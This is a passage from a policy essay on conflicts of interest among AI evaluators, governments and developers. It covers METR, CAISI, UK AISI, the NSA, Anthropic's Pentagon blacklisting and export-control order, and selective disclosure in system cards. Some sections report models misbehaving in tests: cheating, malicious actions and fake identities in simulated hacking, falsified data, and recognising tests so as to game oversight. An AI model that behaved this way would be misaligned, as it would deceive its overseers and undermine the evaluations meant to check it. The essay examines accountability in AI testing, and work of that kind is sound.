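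This admission was unusually candid, and part of it does not concern METR's own interests. Even an evaluator that planned to close the next day might soften a report so that developers would keep inviting other investigators. Honest, public-spirited people can have this reason to be lenient, so an evaluator's good character does not rule out the problem.

Other evidence suggests that evaluators can criticize a developer without losing access. OpenAI brought METR in to investigate Hugging Face about a month after METR published its findings on Sol's cheating, so that criticism did not end the relationship. OpenAI also gave METR more data when METR complained. The closest case to retaliation, Anthropic's decision to leave UK AISI out of testing Mythos 5.1, probably had more to do with American policy.

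The observed part of the case is therefore small. One evaluator has admitted that its relationships affected how it drafted a report, and has disclosed that it edited the tone after feedback. The claim that developers punish harsh reports, or that evaluators change their conclusions to avoid punishment, is still mostly an argument from incentives. I find

 the argument plausible, but testing it would require a comparison between reports by evaluators who needed another invitation and reports by evaluators who did not.

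### When the client is a government

METR lists UK AISI as both a partner and a funder, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems. It also belongs to a consortium that NIST set up and to a cybersecurity task force in California. METR does not state on the same page how much UK AISI and the European AI Office pay, or whether either may review what METR publishes.

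Advising on methods may involve few secrets, but an evaluator who tests an unreleased model for an agency has to satisfy both the agency and the developer. The developer can object to anything that reveals how it trained the model, and the agency can object to anything that reveals what it considers dangerous, so a report that would pass either review alone might not pass both.

If the work is classified, the evaluator's staff need security clearances, which the state grants to individuals and can withdraw. Cleared researchers may be unable to discuss their findings with colleagues who lack clearance, including those who would normally check their work. They also have to make sure their later, unclassified research doesn't reveal anything they learned in secret. METR already separates staff by project to protect developers' secrets, but it sets those rules itself and can change them if they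 get in the way of good research.

The evaluator could also lose the right to publish altogether. METR's agreements with OpenAI left it free to report anything that depended only on public information, but an agency that pays for a test may want to own the results. An agency that has stopped publishing its own findings, as CAISI has, would be unlikely to let a contractor publish theirs.

In return, the evaluator may depend less on the developer. If an agency obtains the model and chooses the testers, a company cannot get rid of a critical evaluator by not inviting it back. This protection would be weaker with CAISI or UK AISI, because a developer unhappy with their choice of tester could still withhold its next model. The European Union's code of practice goes further, because its signatories commit to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, information, time and resources. An evaluator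 could cite that commitment if a developer shut it out, although Hurel and colleagues note that nobody has settled what "sufficient" access means.

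## Where do the conflicts of interest lie?

Independent evaluators depend on developers for access, but developers depend on governments for much more, including contracts, permission to export and influence over new rules. Any of these dependencies can create a conflict of interest, which arises when someone who owes others an impartial judgement stands to gain or lose by it. A conflict is actual if the interest bears on a decision that a person or agency is making, even honestly, and merely possible if the interest exists but nobody has shown that it bears on a real decision.

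### A government that tests, buys and punishes

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. Talks about a wider military deployment broke down that September, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), but Anthropic ruled out its use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that the limits left operational decisions to the military.

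Officials responded by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries, as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) notes. They used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, one in California and one in Washington. In June, while both cases were under way, a second dispute began over export controls. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* and Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* give the main dates in the Pentagon dispute, and Anthropic's posts give those of the June order.

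| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 27 | President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally found a supply-chain risk; his department then ordered the removal of Claude from its systems within 180 days |
| Late March | Judge Rita Lin in California blocked one designation while the case proceeded |
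| April | The appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation |
| June 9 | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to vetted organisations |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone |
| June 26 | The government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again |
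| June 30 | The government lifted the export controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day |
| August 27 | Lin struck down the designation in her case |
| September 25 | The appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one |
| October 13 | Anthropic asked the appeals court for a rehearing |
| November 18 | The government opposed the request |

The courts disagreed partly because the statutes define the risk differently. The statute in Lin's case defines it as an "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a product, and she held that openly enforcing limits in a contract does not meet that definition. According to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), she also wrote that the government could not "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views."

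The statute in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. It found that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" losing functions it considered necessary, according to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). It also rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

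The majority's reading could affect safety research at other companies. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and testers often advise on which refusals to strengthen. If an agency can treat that training as a supply-chain risk, a developer that wants the agency's business has a reason to weaken any safeguard the agency dislikes. The ruling concerned tasks that the Pentagon considered necessary, so it probably does not affect refusals to help terrorists.

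The litigation is unfinished. The government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

The government has an actual conflict of interest. The NSA is part of the department that blacklisted Anthropic, yet it was using the latest version of Mythos when the June order arrived, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). CAISI is part of the department that issued the June order. Staff who assess Claude at either agency therefore work for leaders who have publicly taken a position against Anthropic. But American officials kept testing Anthropic's models during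 the lawsuits, which suggests that the testing was at least partly separate from the dispute. Without the results, outsiders cannot tell whether the dispute affected the findings.

### The export-control order of June 12

The June order began with a warning from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies much of its computing power. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found in Fable 5. The next day, at the president's direction, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned Amodei that a letter was coming, and it arrived at 5:21 p.m. After reading it, Amodei told Lutnick that it would force the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

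Protect Democracy's court brief says that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, citing a complaint in another lawsuit and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. The article does not contain that figure and says only that the company pulled the models within hours. Anthropic's own *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) does not mention a deadline.

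Export-control law lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement immediately by letter, without public consultation. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. The letter was secret until Bloomberg published it on June 16, according to a Harvard Law Review essay. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, so it blocked all users. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein pointed out that banning them could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. On its face, the order would also have excluded UK AISI, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

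The two sides gave incompatible accounts of the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. An unnamed official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic replied that the jailbreak exposed only minor, previously known flaws. It later reported that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic had a stake in the result of that test, but outside security experts also told the administration that other leading models had the same problem.

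Cooperation before launch did little to protect Anthropic. The company says that the US government helped test Fable's safeguards and then explicitly approved the release. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, objected that within a day of a corporate complaint, officials had disabled a model they had already cleared. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration answered that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic had said at launch that no developer could rule out jailbreaks, and that honest warning became part of the case against it.

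CAISI's conclusions are also hard to establish. CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first set of changes, according to the US official cited by Axios. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong." If the old safeguards were already that strong, the ban looks excessive. CAISI may have thought them strong overall but weak at one point, which would reconcile the two accounts, but it has published nothing that would let a reader check.

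The order may have been retaliation for the Pentagon dispute, but the public evidence does not establish this. Rozenshtein noted two reasons for suspicion. The government reportedly did not plan similar controls on comparable models, and Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. But a White House official told Axios that the two disputes were "completely unrelated". The administration also had a separate grievance. Some weeks earlier, it had threatened export controls because a foreign company, which it linked to the Chinese Communist Party, had access to Mythos.

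The conflict exists whatever the motive. The department that banned the models also employed some of the testers whose judgement helped decide when the ban would end. Those testers would have found it awkward to report that their own secretary had overreacted.

The order may have changed how Anthropic deals with the government. One US official told Axios that the company eventually understood it had to be on the government's side to succeed. On June 12 Anthropic wrote that the order did not meet its standard of a transparent and fair process. On June 30 it called the outcome "constructive" and promised officials earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and a large amount of computing power. It also promised to show them its reports on misuse before publishing them, which would give officials a chance to object, though not necessarily the power to edit.

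Gratitude and relief could also explain the warmer tone. Anthropic kept criticising the government. It still wanted formal rules that applied equally to all developers, and in October it told the appeals court that the Pentagon had retaliated against it for its speech about AI safety, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The order may still have made the company more cautious about disclosing a weak safeguard, which outsiders would find much harder to see.

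### OpenAI's restricted release

On June 26, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had requested this and that it had told officials who the partners were. It also said this process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks.

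TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relays a report by The Information that officials would approve customers case by case. The administration believed a staggered release would let intelligence agencies identify threats before hostile users got the model. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The model went on general sale on July 9.

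A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted". The official may well be legally right, since the executive order disclaims any licensing power. But OpenAI received the request around the time that the government was showing, through its treatment of Anthropic, what it could do to a company it considered uncooperative. OpenAI could therefore see the risk of refusing even without a legal order.

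OpenAI faced an actual conflict of interest because the officials examining its model also had a say in when it could sell the model widely. This gave it a commercial reason to avoid contradicting them publicly. But it criticised the process in the same post that announced its compliance, so the pressure had limits. There is no public evidence that OpenAI changed a safety finding to secure the release.

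### The NSA defends networks and breaks into them

The NSA helps protect American networks, but it also collects intelligence by exploiting flaws in software that foreign targets use. When it finds a flaw, it can tell the software's maker, which can protect everyone, including those targets, or it can keep quiet and go on using the flaw, which leaves everyone else who runs the software exposed.

American agencies settle this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017.

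1. An agency that discovers a flaw unknown to the public submits it, with a recommendation to disclose or keep it.
2. Other agencies say whether the flaw affects their work and whether they agree.
3. If they disagree, a board drawn from military, intelligence and civilian agencies considers the case. Its members weigh how widely people use the software and how likely others are to find the flaw against its value for intelligence and law enforcement. They also consider the effects on American companies and foreign relations.
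4. The board tries to reach a consensus and otherwise votes. An agency that loses can appeal to more senior officials.
5. If the government keeps the flaw, the board looks at it again every year.

The NSA provides the secretariat for this process and has a strong interest in its decisions. In 2015 it said that it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. The percentage does not show how serious the remaining flaws were, or how long the agency used the others before disclosing them, so it is only partly reassuring. In the best-known failure, the NSA reportedly exploited a Windows flaw for years. In 2017 an unknown group leaked the agency's tool for exploiting it, and attackers built the tool into the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals.

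Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* explains that models such as Mythos greatly increase the stakes because they can find thousands of unknown flaws in common software. When Anthropic discovered this ability, it gave a preview to about 150 organisations involved in cyber defence so they could start patching. Under the executive order, the government may get a model up to 30 days before such partners do. An earlier draft of the order proposed 90 days.

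Suppose the NSA uses that month to search a popular web server and finds 50 flaws. The equities process should cover all 50, but the board may struggle to review large batches case by case. The government disclosed only 39 flaws through the process in fiscal year 2023, according to its unclassified report. The charter also lets nondisclosure agreements with companies restrict what the government may do with a flaw. The terms on which a developer shares a model could therefore affect whether the software's maker learns of a flaw.

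If a model finds a flaw easily, anyone else who gets the model will probably find it too, so the NSA gains less from keeping the flaw secret than it would if the flaw had taken a specialist a year to discover. But the agency can preserve its advantage for longer if the model is released late or to few users, and the NSA's director decides which models the early-access scheme covers.

The NSA has an actual conflict of interest, because it must weigh its intelligence mission against its defensive one whenever it finds a security flaw. A more serious suspicion is that it has kept flaws it found with an unreleased model secret, or sought to delay a release so that others would not find them. No public case supports this, but the agency would keep such a case secret. The developer may not know either, because it cannot always see what the NSA does with its model.

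### What developers gain from taking part

Developers can benefit from government testing even if nobody pays them for it, most clearly by gaining access to a large customer. After the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic failed, the government signed new deals with rival developers. Anthropic says the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business. As a litigant, Anthropic has a reason to give a high figure, but even a fraction of that amount would be a strong incentive to stay on good terms with officials. A developer that sells models to the same government that tests them has an actual conflict of interest when it decides how frankly to discuss a government finding.

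Official praise is also valuable. Anthropic quoted CAISI's favourable view of its safeguards in the post announcing that Fable was going back on sale. It had filed confidentially for a share offering a few weeks earlier, with its latest valuation above $900 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Investors would want to know that the dispute was over and that government experts thought well of the product. There is no evidence that Anthropic published the praise for investors' benefit, and customers needed the same reassurance, so this is only a possible conflict. Anthropic also made Fable less convenient to use for the sake of safety, by deliberately setting its filters to block many harmless requests and requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days.

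A less obvious benefit is influence over the rules. Anthropic said on June 30 that it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach behind the executive order. It offered to contribute tests and tools that the government could "apply across the field". Smaller rivals cannot read the resulting framework, so they cannot tell whether it favours companies that build models the way Anthropic does.

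Anthropic is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score each jailbreak on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could discover it

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same thing. Anthropic was therefore helping to write a standard that would make the jailbreak look less serious, just after losing its main products over it. This is an actual conflict of interest, though the criterion is sensible, because officials need to separate new dangers from ones that any user can already create with another model. Anthropic has described the proposal publicly and invited other developers to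 join, so they can at least contest it.

### From the labs to the testing bodies

The Trump administration treated ties to a developer as disqualifying when it chose a director for CAISI in April 2026. It first picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*, officials pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. The Commerce Department gave a milder account in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), saying it decided to move in a different direction while he was still completing the formalities. MeriTalk cited a Washington Post report that officials had asked him to resign.

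His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall had also worked in naval research and on national security at the White House, and came to CAISI from MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. Axios reported that he resigned on July 20, three months after taking over. Neither he nor the department appears to have explained why. Arvind Raman, director of NIST since June, became CAISI's acting director while officials looked for a successor, according to Quartz (2026).

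Burns had a possible conflict, because he might have gone easy on former colleagues or been harder on them to prove his fairness. The usual remedy is recusal, in which an official takes no part in decisions about a former employer. Recusal from two of the most important companies would have been awkward, but not absurd, for the head of a small agency that tests only a few. He was removed during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so his removal may have helped the government in that dispute as well as making testing more impartial. Fall's career suggests more distance from the developers but closer ties to the state.

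CAISI's staff are federal employees, so general ethics rules apply to them. A criminal statute bars them from working on a specific matter that would affect their own finances. A standard exemption for holdings of up to $15,000 in publicly traded shares does not cover shares in private companies, which Anthropic and OpenAI were when Burns was appointed. A former employee who still owned shares in either would normally have to sell them, get a waiver or stay out of tests of that company's models. A separate rule normally requires new officials to stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year, unless the agency authorises them to take part.

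Officials who leave government may take a job at a developer. They may not represent the developer to the government on a specific matter they handled in office, but they can work on that matter internally.

The Civil Service Management Code requires UK AISI's staff to declare shareholdings whose value they could increase through their official position. Under separate rules, for up to two years after leaving, they may also need permission to take an outside job.

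These rules deal with the obvious cases, but outsiders usually cannot see how officials apply them. The most senior American officials file public financial disclosures, but most technical staff who have to disclose anything do so confidentially, and an agency need not announce when a tester is recused from a test. The rules also barely cover influences other than money, such as friendship with former colleagues or hopes of a job that nobody has yet discussed.

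### Why accept any of these conflicts?

Governments have some necessary knowledge that no one else has, notably about nuclear weapons and foreign hackers. Excluding government agencies would remove some conflicts of interest, but it would leave developers to judge many of the worst risks on their own.

Few researchers know how to test frontier models, and many of them learned by building such models. CAISI's predecessor appointed Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, as its head of AI safety, and UK AISI recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind to lead its research. Barring everyone who has worked for an AI developer would make both bodies more independent, but much less able to test models well.

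A tester with no connections may get no access, as METR's experience with developers suggests. People with connections sometimes report unwelcome findings. Amazon had billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic's success and still reported the Fable jailbreak to the Treasury, though critics dispute how serious the finding was and Amazon's motives are not fully known. Someone without connections could have found the same jailbreak, since Fable was on public sale, but probably could not have reached the Treasury secretary by telephone.

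These are good arguments for involving governments and experienced researchers, but they do not justify every combination of roles. CAISI could use its expertise without answering to the official who can ban a model, and the NSA could assess a model's hacking ability while defenders started looking for flaws to fix. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models on the basis of third-party assessments, with safeguards against political favouritism. In June, the Commerce Department had the power to block a model but no publicly known safeguard against favouritism.

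## Does publishing protect a safety lab's independence?

A safety lab that depends on a government for contracts, permissions or secret information can answer its critics by pointing to its published work. Labs rarely explain why this should reassure anyone, but a good argument would go roughly as follows.

1. Other researchers can check published methods, so a lab that bends a result to please an agency risks exposure.
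2. Readers can compare a lab's reports over time, and notice if it becomes gentler about an agency or a company after it starts working with them.
3. A lab needs a good reputation to recruit researchers and persuade readers, and it would damage that reputation if it hid a finding and other researchers found out.
4. A lab that has already promised to publish is harder to pressure, because an official who wants silence has to ask it to break its word.

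The closest published version of this argument seems to come from Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored the safety policies of twelve developers. They argue that developers often respond to public assessment, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators, and that if a company states how much risk it will accept, others can see when it later weakens that commitment. Their argument is about companies' policies rather than people who test models for governments. UK AISI relies on a private version of the fourth step when it approves its methods and a draft report before a model arrives.

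Brundage and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that transparency alone cannot justify trust in frontier developers, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

### What other researchers can check

Publishing a method helps people find mistakes in it. For example, the maintainers of SEC-bench Pro, a public test of whether models can find security flaws, published the program that grades the answers. OpenAI found that the program could not reliably tell which flaw a model had exploited, and reported an improvement to the maintainers. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also corrected its own scores for the model on a set of medical questions 19 days after release, because it had misconfigured the original test.

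Outsiders often lack the materials they need for this kind of checking. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's card. Some of these results depended on the company's internal testing frameworks and proprietary methods. When Simula published its analysis, outsiders could not query the models either, because Anthropic had switched them off to comply with the June export order.

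Confidential work for governments is even harder to check, because testers keep their methods private and often use versions of a model that the public never gets. Repeating a classified test could be illegal.

Even a perfect replication would only confirm what the lab chose to report. Suppose a lab tests whether a model will help with hacking and with biological weapons, but publishes only the hacking results. Another team could reproduce every published number without learning whether the model helps with biological weapons.

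Replication also doesn't help with questions the lab never asked. An evaluator that works for an intelligence agency might avoid studying how well a model could monitor dissidents, and this omission would not introduce an error into any published paper. The evaluator need not be dishonest. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that bias can unconsciously affect what experts notice and which evidence they pursue. They compare the problem to forensic science, which had to develop safeguards because expertise and good intentions did not prevent bias.

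### Changes in tone

Publishing makes some changes easy to find, particularly when the publisher keeps a log. According to the log in the Astra card, OpenAI revised the alignment section (on whether the model behaves as its developer intends) six days after release. It added a warning that a test with no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and removed a chart "to reduce confusion". A reader of the current card can tell that the chart existed, but needs an old copy to see what it showed.

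In the card, OpenAI also renamed one of its measurements from "undermining evaluation validity" to "oversight gaming". It covers cases where a model works out how its overseers will judge it and acts on this in a way that spoils the test. OpenAI says the new name describes the mechanism more specifically, which is true, but it also sounds less serious. Publication lets readers see that the name changed, but not how much its milder sound influenced the choice.

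Websites that track changes can help when a publisher's own change log lacks detail. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) recorded 251 modified sentences in one July update to that card. Many of the changes were to spacing, punctuation and page numbers, and the site rated the update low in severity. Readers could easily miss a softened sentence among so many trivial edits, although anyone with both versions could look for it.

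Stelling and colleagues had the same difficulty with safety policies, even though the policies were public and researchers had examined them line by line against 65 criteria. They found that some developers' commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, and that without a change log, outsiders cannot easily tell a reasonable adaptation from a retreat.

The biggest limitation is that the public record does not include drafts. METR edited the tone of its Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI, and readers know this only because METR told them. If a lab softens every draft before anyone outside sees it, its published tone may never change. The comparison also requires reports from before the relationship began, and an evaluator that has always worked with governments has none.

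### Reputation and promises

Researchers care what their colleagues think of them, and a lab caught faking a result would probably lose staff and collaborators. But confidentiality makes it unlikely that other people would find out.

Publishing also protects a lab's independence only if the lab's peers disapprove of withholding findings. Kalkar and colleagues cite research by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who found that many evaluators share social networks with employees of frontier companies and hold similar views about AI risk. In a group like this, keeping quiet about a national security finding may look responsible rather than cowardly. Agencies also prefer to work with people who are known for discretion. A lab can therefore improve its reputation through silence as well as candour, depending on whose opinion matters more to it.

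Kalkar and her co-authors belong to organisations that work on AI evaluation, so they may benefit if governments use evaluators outside the current small group. They may still be right about the group, but their potential interest is a reason to want more evidence on how much the group's shared views affect its findings.

Public scores for safety policies suggest that reputational pressure has not achieved much so far. In SaferAI's assessment, Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best-scoring company on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so technical difficulty does not fully explain the low scores. But AI risk management is young, and the scores might have been even lower without outside scrutiny.

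The value of a promise to publish depends on its wording and on what happens when someone breaks it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies signed voluntary commitments, including one to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing a model's risks (quoted in PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*). But Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card, Google's name for a short system card. A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming".

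Google's first safety report on the model came out almost a month after the public got access, and did not mention external testing. Google later said it had given UK AISI the model only after release. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, accused the company of effectively ignoring its commitments. Those commitments gave critics a public standard to hold Google to, but they did not get the information out on time.

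Other promises are worded so loosely that they would be much harder to break. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for outside involvement "where required or appropriate", and UK AISI has said it aims to publish a select portion of its results. An official could ask either organisation to keep a finding quiet, and it could comply without breaking its promise. A promise that named the tests, the publication date and the permitted reasons for delay would offer much more protection. Even then, a lab could not keep a promise to publish something the government had lawfully classified. CAISI's reports also stopped despite the precedent its predecessor had set.

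### Fifty papers on something else

Safety labs publish a lot of research unrelated to their confidential work. Much of it is excellent, but it is weak evidence of independence because a compromised lab could have published it too.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks a lab is equally likely to be independent or compromised. Suppose also that 95 percent of independent labs and 90 percent of compromised labs regularly publish papers on how models work internally. If the lab regularly publishes such papers, the reader should raise the probability that it is independent from 50 percent to 51 percent.

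A report that criticised the lab's own government partner would be much better evidence of independence. If 30 percent of independent labs would publish one, but only 5 percent of compromised labs would, seeing such a report should raise a reader's estimate that the lab is independent from 50 percent to about 86 percent. By the same reasoning, UK AISI's August report on the incident in its own test is better evidence of its candour than its papers on testing methods.

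### A worked example of selective disclosure

In another invented example, a lab runs 100 confidential tests, 40 of which reveal a serious problem. It publishes 80 percent of the benign results but only 20 percent of the serious ones.

| | Serious problem | No serious problem | Total | Share that are serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40% |
| Published | 8 | 48 | 56 | 14% |
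| Unpublished | 32 | 12 | 44 | 73% |

Even if every published report were accurate, readers would underestimate how often the tests find serious problems. They would see serious problems in about one report in seven, when the true rate is two in five.

A second lab that ran only 56 tests, found 8 serious problems and published everything would have the same public record as the first lab. Readers couldn't tell the two apart from that record, because the difference is in the results the first lab didn't publish.

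This can happen even if nobody at the first lab is hiding anything. Serious findings are more likely to contain dangerous details, to involve problems that take a long time to fix and can't be discussed until then, or to concern a model that the developer then decides not to release. Withholding these reports would mislead the public even if each decision was reasonable.

If the lab listed every test, even without the results, readers would know that 44 reports were missing. They could then work out that the true share of serious findings was between 8 percent, if all the missing results were benign, and 52 percent, if they were all serious. That range is wide, but it would stop a careful reader from settling on 14 percent. The list would also distinguish the two labs, since the second would have no missing reports.

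If each entry on the list showed whether the testers had raised a serious concern, the reader would see the true figure of 40 percent without reading the full reports.

A list might also change what the lab publishes, because journalists and legislators could ask about particular gaps. If the lab responded by publishing 60 percent of its serious findings instead of 20 percent, it would publish 72 reports, 24 of them serious. The serious share of its published reports would rise to 33 percent, which is still below the true share but much closer to it.

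Nobody outside the labs and agencies knows the real rates, which could be much better or worse than these. NIST's total for CAISI does not help much, because readers cannot match the published reports to particular tests.

### What the Astra card tells readers

The public most often learns from system cards that a government has tested a model. OpenAI's September 3, 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra describes two sets of tests by UK AISI, one by Apollo Research, and work by other outside organisations.

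| Tester | Subject | Time allowed | Result in the card | Limits in the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Whether Astra attacks forbidden targets or sabotages safety research | Not stated | Malicious actions in 60 of 499 simulated hacking tests when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly; no unprompted sabotage of research | Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated; the tests covered few kinds of bad behaviour |
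| UK AISI | Whether people could monitor Astra by reading its written reasoning | "Limited", with no figure | Astra followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93 percent of samples, against 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI could not complete tests of Astra working as an agent, and made no claim about how easy it is to monitor overall |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Three days, two of them with fast access and visible reasoning | Falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra often recognised that it was in a test, so Apollo considered the low rates weak evidence |

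OpenAI's account is fairly candid. On launch day, the company reported that Astra had written malicious code and created fake identities in UK AISI's simulations, and it gave reasons to distrust some of the more favourable results. It also admitted in the card's opening summary that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

But the summary's seven main points leave out UK AISI's finding about attacks. The summary says that Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and cites OpenAI's own simulation, in which Astra did better. The description of UK AISI's attack test comes much further on and includes no figure for Sol. UK AISI published the comparison in its own report later that month, and Astra did worse.

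The comparison may not have been ready in time for the card, which mentions that UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments. UK AISI's later figure for Astra, 29.2 percent, is also higher than the card's 60 out of 499 (12 percent), but the figures may come from different versions of the test, so the gap does not show that OpenAI understated the result. Still, someone who relied on the card would have known about the attacks but not that the older model carried them out less often. Readers learned this because UK AISI could publish separately.

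It is also hard to tell who wrote the card's passages on UK AISI's findings. They describe the findings in the third person without quoting a report, so UK AISI may have written them, approved them or only supplied the data. Readers cannot tell from the passage on attacks whether OpenAI changed anything in response to the findings. Knowing that Apollo had three days helps readers judge how far to rely on its results, but UK AISI's "limited" time could mean anything from an afternoon to several weeks.

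### Anthropic's and Google's disclosures

Anthropic has also named government testers in its system cards. Its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a section on red-teaming with CAISI, as part of the tests for biological risk. An earlier card has separate sections for CAISI and UK AISI. This kind of consistency makes a missing tester easier to notice.

In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. A company that used its card only for promotion would probably have left the estimate unchanged.

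Anthropic also cited METR's testing to support a different assessment in the card, describing METR's findings as "consistent with" it. That phrase could mean that METR independently reached the same conclusion or only that it found nothing to contradict Anthropic's, and METR's own wording would show which.

*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that UK AISI's exclusion from testing Mythos 5.1 caused concern inside the institute and elsewhere in the British government. The Financial Times based its report on people familiar with the matter. Readers should be able to learn which of the usual testers did not see a model without relying on anonymous sources.

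Google has tended to be vaguer about who tests its models. The AI Agent Index, compiled at MIT, noted that Google mentioned outside testers for its Gemini app without naming them. In a post about its partnership with UK AISI, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testers of its models, including Gemini 3, but did not say what each had tested, for how long or what they had found.

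Naming outside testers is still useful, because journalists and researchers then know whom to ask. A commenter on the blog thezvi complained that Google had not named Gemini 3's outside testers, and suggested that known testers could confirm the basic facts on release day and publish their detailed reports later. This would take little effort and make it harder for a developer to overstate how much testing had taken place, but the testers would need contracts that let them speak.

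### Would publishing everything be dangerous?

Publishing the full transcript of a test would sometimes be dangerous, because it could help someone build a weapon or bypass a safeguard. That is a reason to withhold particular details, but the public could still learn a lot about the test without them.

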